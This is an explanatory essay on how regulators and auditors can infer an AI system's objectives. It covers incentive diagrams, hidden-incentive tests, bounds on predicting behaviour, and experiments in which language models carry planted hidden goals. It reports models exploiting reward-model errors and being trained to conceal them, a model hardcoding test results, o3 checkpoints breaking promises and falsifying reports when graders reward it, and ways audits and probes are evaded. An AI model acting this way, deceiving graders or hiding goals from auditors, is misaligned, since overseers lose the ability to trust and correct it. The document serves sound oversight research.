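Two companies' recommenders can make the same choices all year even if their objectives differ, as the results on rewards showed. Suppose company A scores a list of recommendations only by the minutes users spend tonight, while company B adds the minutes they spend next month. Their logs could be identical even though their incentives differ. In B's causal diagram, a path leads from the list through next month's taste to the score. A's diagram has no such path, because A finishes counting before users' taste changes. A regulator could find this difference in the training code but not in the logs.

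Without a path there is no incentive, whatever numbers describe the viewers. A path makes an incentive possible, but whether one exists depends on those numbers. Company B, for example, would gain nothing from changing tastes if every taste kept people watching equally long. An auditor can therefore clear A from documents alone, but a case against B also requires evidence about viewers, perhaps from B's own experiments. Everitt and colleagues list as a limitation that their method requires knowing the causal relationships, though they add that these often follow from design choices.

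Developers can use the same reasoning to remove an incentive by design. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an approval score. It applies the test for instrumental control incentives to show that the agent has no incentive to control later states, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control all of them. For recommenders, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences instead of actual clicks, so that the system gets no extra reward for changing the user's opinions. But the separate model must predict what the user would have clicked with their original opinions. If it learned from users whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, its predictions will reflect that influence, so an auditor would have to check the model's training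 data too.

A diagram does not show how strong an incentive is, and it omits side effects. An auditor who read Company A's documents would find no fault with its objective, but could not conclude from them that its viewers were unharmed.

### Why the training process matters

To infer the diagram from a system's behaviour instead of from documents, an auditor needs to know how the system would act if its actions had different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy in that case. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right, and ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time by going right and 30% by going left. If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse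 learns of this, it should start going left, which would be evidence that it is after the cheese. A record of the mouse going right every time before the change is not enough to show this, because a mouse with a fixed habit would leave the same record.

The mouse experiment would usually fail on a trained AI model whose weights no longer change, because the model would keep applying the same rule if someone changed its environment. Kenton and colleagues generally treat the training process and the model it produces, taken together, as the agent, because retraining in the new environment would produce a different policy. An auditor would need to retrain a recommender on viewers who respond differently to repeat the experiment, so the training documents are a more practical source of evidence.

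### Tests for hidden incentives

Early experiments showed that those documents have to describe the whole training process. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that can improve their results by changing the data they will face later, as a recommender does if it makes its users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would raise performance, *revealed* if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner does it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

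They built two very simple environments in which a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them removes all randomness from the other in the next round, so the learner can accept a worse score now to make the next round easier.

The other environment is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects therefore gets −½ per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. With γ set to zero, only the current round counts, so defecting is the intended behaviour and a learner that defects passes the test.

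Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests, but they often failed when combined with population-based training in large populations. This method trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts their settings. The reward stayed the same, but selection favoured learners that had set themselves up for a good later round. Retraining and selection at a company could have the same effect, so code with γ = 0 does not prove that the whole process optimises only for immediate reward.

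Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed for a reason unrelated to an outer loop. In three of five runs with γ = 0, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent mostly repeated its previous action, so it mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation, for a reward of 0, and defection follow defection, for a reward of −½. This made cooperation look better than it was. A diagram of that objective has no path to a later reward, yet the agent behaved as if there were one. The diagram tests describe optimal policies, but a learner that falls short of the optimum can act as if it had a long-term plan.

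Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Across 20 runs, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. At equal accuracy, it caused more drift only once accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the incentive.

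All this required an environment the researchers could restart. They ran the same learner from matched random seeds with and without the outer loop, and attributed the difference to the loop. The regulator has logs from only one run and nothing to compare it with. The results are also a reason to be cautious about simple tests. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier actions, brought failures close to the ordinary level in most settings of the two simple tests, but it did not work in the news simulation.

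Applying the tests to language models is harder. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later proposal which shares an author with the 2020 paper, points out that the tests evaluate learning algorithms, not finished models. Someone could explain the game in a prompt, but a failure would be hard to interpret, since the model might be imitating a character that plans ahead. The proposal favours training the model further inside the game, with rewards for the current round only. Even then, a capable model might recognise the test, especially if the original paper was in its training data. Feedback also comes from users, who change how they use a language model as they get to know it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) derives evaluation measures that allow for this.

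### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

Claim 5 is about conditions missing from the records. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that the auditor has much better records than any regulator is likely to have. They contain unlimited data, cover every decision in every kind of situation, and include the utility the system received each time. The paper then analyses what the system would do if someone changed the environment.

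The theory treats the system as if it had an internal model of cause and effect and chose the decision that model ranks highest. This describes the system's behaviour and makes no claim about how it works inside. The system is *grounded* if its internal model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the environment the records come from. In a new condition, it is *weakly predictable* if the auditor can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the auditor can rule out all but one.

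Suppose that the new condition fixes some variable at the value z for everyone, and that the system sees information c about the case before it decides. Among the records of decision d, let p(d) be the share in which the variable already had the value z, and q(d) the share with both z and c. Let m(d) be the average utility in the records with both, on a scale from 0 to 1. Theorem 1 of the paper states that the auditor can rule out a decision d* exactly when, for some other decision d,

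m(d)q(d) / [q(d) + 1 − p(d)] − [m(d*)q(d*) + 1 − p(d*)] / [q(d*) + 1 − p(d*)] > 0.

The first fraction is the lowest expected utility that d could have in the new condition, given the records, and the second is the highest that d* could have. If the first is greater than the second, a grounded system that maximises utility will not choose d*. Otherwise, at least one internal model that fits the records makes d* at least as good as d.

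If the system sees nothing about the individual case, then q = p and the condition becomes simpler:

m(d)p(d) − [m(d*)p(d*) + 1 − p(d*)] > 0.

The records show the outcome under z for the share p of cases that had the value z. For the rest, it could be anything from 0 to 1.

### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments. Patients' blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and the result is either good (1) or bad (0). The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1.

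Patients fall into five equally common types, but neither the system nor the auditor can tell which type a patient is. The table gives the results that produced the records, followed by the results that two possible internal models, A and B, predict when blood pressure is fixed at 1. T0 and T1 are the two treatments.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | T0, records | T1, records | T0, model A | T1, model A | T0, model B | T1, model B |
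|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is already 1, so the second drug changes nothing for them. They disagree about the other three types, which never have a blood pressure of 1 in the records. Treatment 1 is better than treatment 0 by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 under model A, but worse by 0.4 under model B. A system with model A would therefore prescribe treatment 1 and a system with model B would prescribe treatment 0, even though their records up to now would have been identical.

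These are only two of many possible models. Treatment 1 worked for everyone with a blood pressure of 1, who make up 0.4 of the patients, so its average in the new condition lies between 0.4 and 1. Treatment 0 worked for half of them, so its average lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Treatment 1's average minus treatment 0's can therefore be anything from 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 to 1 − 0.2 = +0.8. The records narrow the range, which would otherwise be −1 to +1, but either treatment could still be the better one.

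### When the bounds exclude an action

Now suppose treatment 0 is the unsafe choice, and the share of patients with a blood pressure of 1 rises to p while the success rates among them stay the same. The gap then lies between 0.5p − (1 − p) and 0.5p + (1 − p). At p = 0.8 it is between +0.2 and +0.6, so the auditor can rule out treatment 0. The same is true whenever p is above 2/3.

The same arithmetic gives a rough rule for cases like this one, in which the decision doesn't affect p and the system sees nothing about the individual case. To rule out an action, the safe action's advantage over it in the matching records, multiplied by p, must exceed 1 − p. The advantage is at most 1, so if the new condition held in half the records or fewer, the records can't rule out any action, however bad its results. Opening a platform to thirteen-year-olds is an extreme example, because p is zero if none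 of the logs come from viewers of that age.

Other evidence can narrow the range. If the new condition has several parts, records from a place where someone has already imposed one of them give bounds at least as tight. Knowledge of the causes can also narrow the range. If no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and the result, patients with a blood pressure of 1 would be representative of the rest, and the gap would be exactly 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The system's internal model would also have to be consistent with the absence of such a factor, and neither A nor B is.

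Vague information about the new condition helps much less. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the auditor and the system know only that some mechanism will change, and not how, the auditor cannot rule out any decision. Knowing who the new patients are helps somewhat. In their example, the hospital extends the system to older people, 90% of whom have a blood pressure of 1. The paper's bound for patients with that value still allows treatment 1 to be worse by 0.55. This bound is not the tightest possible, so the true range may be narrower.

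### The system's view of fairness and harm

An auditor may also want to know whether a system "intends" to treat people fairly. Bellot and colleagues call a system fair in this sense if, according to its internal model, a person's expected utility would have been the same had they belonged to another group. They prove that an auditor can never determine this from the records. If the average utility for one group is 0.7, the system's internal model may imply that membership of the other group would have changed it by anything from −0.7 to +0.3. The range always includes zero and is always one unit wide, so the auditor can conclude neither that the system intends to be unfair nor that it is close to fair.

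The paper's introduction makes the same claim about harm, but its theorems support a weaker conclusion. The paper counts a decision as harming someone if a different decision would have left them better off. In the medical records, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so between 20% and 60% of patients would do well on treatment 1 but badly on treatment 0. A grounded system must believe that choosing treatment 0 over treatment 1 harms a share of patients within that range. The auditor cannot find the exact figure, but can reject a company's claim that its system believes treatment 0 harms no one. The result on fairness also depends on the definition. The paper shows that records do limit what the system may believe about fairness if fairness means only that group membership has no direct effect on utility when everything else is held fixed.

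### If the system is not competent or not optimal

All these bounds assume that the system understands its current environment and acts on that understanding. Bellot and colleagues suggest this assumption may be reasonable for a system trained by reinforcement learning in the environment itself. It is less plausible for a recommender trained only on old logs, which may have learned that sad videos are associated with long sessions without learning whether the videos cause the long sessions.

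Small errors in the system's probabilities widen the range gradually. If those probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of distance between distributions, the medical gap can lie anywhere from −0.55 to +0.88, instead of −0.4 to +0.8. If the system is so poorly grounded that its beliefs could be anything, the records place no limit on the gap.

A system may also be only approximately optimal, ignoring differences in utility smaller than some margin. At p = 0.8, treatment 1 is better by at least 0.2, so the auditor can still rule out treatment 0 if the margin is 0.1 but not if it is 0.25. A system that reliably chose badly could take the action that the theorem excludes.

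The theorem's most fragile assumption is that the system pursues the utility in the records, which is hard to establish from records of behaviour. Bellot and colleagues relax it by supposing that the medical system judges health by its own standard, and that when the recorded marker shows a good result, the system agrees at least 90% of the time. The gap can then range from −0.64 to +0.82. If nothing is known about the agreement, the range is −1 to +1.

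Even 90% agreement limits only one kind of disagreement. The system might still count patients as healthy when the marker shows that they are not. Treatment 0 could then get a perfect score under the system's objective, so the auditor could never rule it out, even if every patient in the records had a blood pressure of 1. To rule out an action, the auditor needs a limit on both kinds of disagreement.

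Bellot and colleagues warn that their bounds may be unreliable where feedback is important, and a recommender's choices affect the viewers it later serves. The medical example still shows how records can fail, but its bounds may not hold in the regulator's case.

### Asking the system instead

Some of the missing information may be in the policy itself. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent accepts goals as inputs, an auditor can recover its model of the environment by querying it, without running the environment. The auditor offers the agent a choice between two goals that it cannot pursue together. The agent's first action shows which goal it is more likely to achieve, and the auditor uses a series of such choices to estimate P, the probability that an action leads to a given situation.

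The guarantee depends on competence. Suppose the agent can handle goals made up of n steps, and its chance of success is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in the estimate is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)]).

If an agent achieves at least half the best possible success rate over 101 steps, an estimate of a 50% probability is off by at most 10 percentage points. The proof assumes that the agent observes everything relevant and that the environment's rules never change. In experiments, the method also worked on agents much less competent than the proof requires.

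A recommender with one built-in objective takes no goals as input, so a regulator could not use the method on it directly. Richens and colleagues also prove that one can recover nothing useful about the environment from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes. Short-sighted training can remove a recommender's incentive to change viewers' tastes, but it also prevents a regulator from using this method to find out what the system has learned about them.

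## Experiments: what weights, training data and queries add

Theorems set limits on what an auditor can infer, but they give little idea of how well auditors do with a real model. Researchers measure this by training a hidden goal, called a *planted objective*, into a model and checking whether auditors who don't know the goal can identify it. Most of these experiments use language models, which an auditor can question. A video recommender can't answer questions, so its regulator could not use some of the techniques that worked best.

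### Four teams and one hidden objective

Much of the later work builds on Anthropic's 2025 experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, based the experiment's hidden goal on a weakness in how companies train chatbots. Developers commonly reward a chatbot for answers that score highly with a *reward model*, a second AI that imitates human judgement. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot with information about those mistakes could exploit them.

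A "red team" invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even for omelettes. The red team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts that presented the mistakes as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, as well as new ones that the researchers introduced only at test time. These behaviours are connected only by the information that reward models rate them highly, so the researchers could be fairly confident that the model's objective was to do whatever it thinks reward models rate highly. The held-out mistakes served the same purpose as moving the coin in CoinRun. At first the model readily revealed its objective, so the red team also trained it never to do so.

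Four "blue teams" then investigated the model without knowing how the red team had trained it. Three of them could use the weights and a representative sample of the training data. The fourth had no training data and, according to Goyal and colleagues, could only query the model through an API, the interface that a company offers its customers. After open-ended investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with weights and data succeeded. In the quickest success, a single researcher found the crucial training data in 90 minutes.

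The teams began by chatting with the model and listing its oddities. It put chocolate in a sushi recipe, and when an auditor asked why, it gave a vague answer about depth of flavour. It rated its own sycophancy 8.5 out of 10 when asked. Some auditors used *prefilling*, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. When those words looked like private notes on what to leave out, the model sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.

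The fastest team used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into "features", each of which tends to be active when the text concerns some recognisable subject. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and found, among the active features, one that responded to documents about reward models' mistakes. A team that had found those documents could then easily read the list of mistakes in them, or prompt the model for everything it could output about the mistakes.

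### How much four teams can prove

Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. If one of the four teams was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team limited to queries. That team also lacked both weights and training data, so it's impossible to tell from its failure which of the two mattered. The teams may also have differed in skill. One reader of Anthropic's post doubted that the fourth team was as good as professional jailbreakers, who specialise in getting models to break their own rules.

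A follow-up test suggests that access to the training data contributed more than access to the weights. The researchers ran a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, using the same sentence that the fastest team had given the model. The search found the documents about reward models as effectively as the autoencoder did, without using the weights.

The weights did help with one question that the search could not answer. If an auditor wants to know why the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe, searching the training data for that recipe only returns more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward models' mistakes, and the researchers switched these on and off to establish that they caused the chocolate. Documents and transcripts cannot replace this test, because it requires intervening inside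 the model.

The success of three teams out of four is closer to a best case than to a typical result, mainly because the training data openly discussed the planted behaviour. Real training data is unlikely to include a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with the model. A recommender that narrows viewers' tastes, for example, would have learned to do so from rewards, and its training data would contain no documents describing the behaviour. The documents may also have made the model easier to question. When it generated text from an empty prompt, it revealed information about reward models' mistakes 2.4% of the time. One of the researchers expects the rate would have been about zero if the red team had mixed the documents into the model's original training.

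### Auditing with AI agents

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because they then know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) avoids this problem by using an AI agent as the auditor. With chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, a single agent found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick with an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Semantic search and the interpretability tools helped most. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had also used this game while developing the agent.

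An auditor that reports a hidden goal in every model would score perfectly on these tests, so false alarms matter too. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a human work with an auditing agent on five models. The pair identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. With only two harmless models, though, a method that wrongly flags half of all harmless models would still have a 25% chance of flagging neither. The researchers also had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

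Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the largest test so far, *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by training some models on documents that describe it and others on conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using two methods. The weaker method had the model imitate discreet answers, and the stronger one also penalised revealing ones. Before this last step, models trained on documents admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on demonstrations on about 9%. The stronger method cut these rates to about 2% and 1%, according to their announcement.

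The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. The table gives the success rate across all the models for each tool with a published overall figure.

| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
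|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | No | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, text completion or user sampling | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Automated prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| Automated user sampling | No | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | No | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | No | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. The automated versions use a second model to write many varied inputs, then return all the results at once. Honesty steering changes the model's internal activity by adding a pattern associated with honest answers.

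Access to internals helped only on the easier models. On models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained on demonstrations with the weaker concealment training, the tools made almost no difference. With the stronger concealment training, they did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 points on models trained on documents and 3.8 points on models trained on demonstrations.

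The runs show how an extra tool can make an auditor worse. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Other evidence was accurate but hard to interpret. One model regularly cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, a good clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call it a "tool-to-agent gap" when a tool produces good evidence but the auditor doesn't reach the right conclusion.

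Sometimes the agent's success depended on a single tool. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. With chat alone the agent rarely found this, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor reading logs could have found the behaviour only if some of the logged users had said they worked there.

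### What AuditBench implies about access

Prefilling, text completion and user sampling count as black-box tools because they involve only inputs and outputs, but an ordinary chat window offers none of them. An auditor with the weights can use them at will, while an auditor without them needs the company to provide a suitable interface. A company would therefore be wrong to cite these results as evidence that auditors do not need the weights. The relevant comparison for a regulator is between 35.5% with chat alone and 58.0% with the best technique that a holder of the weights could run.

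The auditors in this test also had no training data, which had been crucial in the four-team experiment. The test therefore can't show whether training data would have made the failed audits succeed.

Results varied more with how the researchers had trained the model than with most of the tools. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with the easiest type of model and 22.2% with the hardest, which combined demonstrations with the stronger concealment training. On the hardest type, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which type is closest to future frontier models. They add that a behaviour planted by narrow training may leave traces that make it easier to find than one that developed gradually. A more capable investigator might do better, but a regulator could hardly rely on ten guesses, because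 it would need to know which one was true before accusing a company.

These rates determine how much a clean audit should lower the estimated chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose a regulator puts that chance at 10% and uses an auditor who never raises a false alarm. If the auditor would find such a behaviour 22.2% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 8%. Automated text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of attempts on the easiest models, and at that rate a clean report would lower the chance to about 1.5%. The regulator has no reliable way to tell which rate applies to the model being audited.

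### Trading access for data and computing power

AuditBench compares tools on a fixed budget, while Goyal and colleagues also vary the budget. Their "auditor" is a *probe*, a small neural network trained for one audit task and tested on cases not used in training. They run each combination of access, queries and computing power 64 times. They measure computing power by the probe's number of adjustable parameters.

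| | Fairness gap | Substituted answer | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | How much do the model's average predictions differ between two groups? | Did the developer pass off the answer to another input as the real one? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models under audit | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
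| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Most useful resource | Queries and probe size | Access to internals | Access to one hidden layer |

For the fairness gap, a larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This small benefit is expected because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs.

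For the other two tasks, the researchers measure success by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply, counting a tie as half. A probe that guesses gets 0.50, and one that always ranks lies above honest replies gets 1. If three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two honest replies score 0.5 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

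Most of the replies a detector flags as lies can be honest even when its AUROC is high. For example, a yes-or-no detector that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest replies has an AUROC of 0.90. If 10 of 1,000 replies are lies, it flags 9 of them along with 99 honest replies, so about 8% of the flagged replies are lies.

A company can cheat in an audit by substituting an answer. When an auditor asks how the model treats a certain applicant, the company runs the model on a similar applicant who gets the opposite result, and reports that result instead. In the experiment, the substitute was the closest input with the opposite prediction and similar confidence. With access only to predictions, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or number of queries, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show which input produced it.

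Averaged over the other resources, access to the model's raw score added 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, bringing the average to about 0.69. The gain from the layer nearest the input is plausible because that layer retains information about the input that later layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. An average of 0.69 is a weak basis for accusing a company of fraud. Cryptographic proofs that an answer came from a given model would address the problem more directly.

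To obtain lies, the researchers used transcripts in which the model had a system prompt with instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the instructions were to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

Here, access to one hidden layer made up for having far fewer transcripts. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and the hidden layer nearest the output. Using that layer with all 3,000 transcripts raised it to 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and with 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Results varied widely between models. From the text of replies alone, the score was 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model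 from Mistral, so a rule that gives auditors enough access to one model may not give them enough for another.

The probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With full access and all the transcripts, their AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on three others. In one of these, the model denied knowing an answer when a user stated a harmful purpose. In another, it chose a different answer under similar pressure, and the probes for two of the models did no better than chance on these lies (0.49 and 0.47). When a probe had access to hidden layers, more training transcripts often slightly lowered its score on unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect traces of the instruction to lie, which is absent when a lie has another cause.

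For an audit of objectives, I would give the 0.67 more weight than the 0.99. The researchers could train their probes because they knew which replies were lies. A regulator who suspects a hidden goal has no labelled examples of the behaviour that goal would produce, so the probes would have to detect kinds of lies they were not trained on.

### Tests that need permission to retrain

The hidden goals in these experiments were all artificial. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, studies a tendency that may arise in ordinary training. The paper calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model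 behaves exactly like one that does what its developers intend, so an auditor cannot tell the two apart from records of good behaviour.

To test whether the model follows the grader or another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, the researchers change the model's beliefs about what each prefers. They do this through further training because a capable model may not believe a strange claim in a prompt, or may recognise the test. They write thousands of made-up documents in which the grader rewards one behaviour and the other party prefers the opposite. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If the copies behave differently, the difference shows which party the model follows.

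Like the experiment with the mouse on the ice, this one tests whether behaviour changes when the reward appears to move. The further training makes the experiment possible for a model whose weights would otherwise stay fixed.

The swap is essential because in early trials, where the documents described only one party's preference, the models inferred the other parties' preferences from it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. When the documents describe two parties with directly conflicting preferences, such an inference can no longer explain the model's choice.

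Let R₁ be the rate of a behaviour when the grader wants it and the other party does not, and R₂ the rate when the preferences are the other way round. The researchers usually report the gap in log-odds,

Δ = ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)],

because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied the test to four checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training, from a run that produced versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They first tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They set up every pairing of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law), which required 36 retrained models for each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints,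 though the growth was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and it can finish the job only by breaking the promise.

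| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint looks very honest in one condition and very dishonest in the other. An auditor who saw transcripts from only the honest condition would have little reason to worry. On a second task, which tempts the model to falsify figures in a report, the gap between conditions was also small early in training and large late in training.

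To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also applied it to three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, each of which they had trained to please a different party. The test identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the version trained to please users, which appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four coding tests. The researchers attribute this to that version's weak training and the original model's existing lean towards the grader, and they may well be right. But in a real audit, nobody would know how the model had leaned before training. The change between checkpoints is therefore better evidence than any single model's score, and an auditor needs several checkpoints to measure it.

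White-box access to a finished model includes permission to train it further, but not necessarily access to earlier checkpoints, so an auditor should ask for these separately. The results apply only to the kinds of task the researchers tested, and the checkpoints without safety training are not the version of o3 that the public used. The test also cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

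A recommender has no beliefs about graders that documents could change, so its regulator would need a different experiment. The regulator could feed the same viewing histories to successive checkpoints and see whether the recommended lists become narrower as training proceeds. The results would be evidence about what training rewarded, but not about whether narrower lists change viewers' tastes.

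### How reliable interpretability is

The white-box tools in AuditBench belong to *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. The field's most ambitious aim is a complete account of a model's mechanisms, which would let auditors look up the model's goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from this aim, which has proved difficult, to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

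Looking inside models remains important despite the shift. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves auditors less to read in a transcript. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have made good progress, and Anthropic uses monitors based on them in its operations. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

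Monitors of a model's internal activity can already find things that transcripts miss. Højmark and colleagues cite one that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4.8 during training. It found signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Anthropic later suppressed the internal representation of the grader in a newer model, Claude Fable 5. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which is much stronger evidence than a suggestive label on a feature.

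Auditors can therefore trust interpretability more when it explains a behaviour they have already seen than when it finds nothing wrong. Better tools will narrow this difference but may never remove it, because theorists have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, having a model's weights does not guarantee that an auditor can detect every hidden behaviour.

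## Estimating deployment behaviour from logs and rebuilt environments

An auditor with a model's weights can compute what the model would do in a given situation, but not how people would respond. Auditors can try to fill this gap in two ways without access to the deployment environment. *Off-policy evaluation* uses people's logged responses to estimate how a different policy would have scored. A *rebuilt environment* replaces the real users and tools with simulated ones or with replayed conversations.

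### Reweighting the logs

Suppose the regulator wants to know how many viewers would return the next day if the recommender offered varied feeds 90% of the time. If varied feeds kept just as many viewers, the recommender would have less to gain from narrowing their tastes. In 1,000 records, the current recommender offered a single-subject feed (A) 900 times and a varied feed (B) 100 times. Viewers returned the next day after 20% of the A feeds and 50% of the B feeds.

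*Importance weighting* counts each record according to how much more often the new policy would have taken the recorded action. If πₒ is the old policy, πₙ the new one and rᵢ the outcome in record i, the estimated score from N records is

V = (1/N) Σ rᵢ × πₙ(aᵢ | sᵢ) / πₒ(aᵢ | sᵢ).

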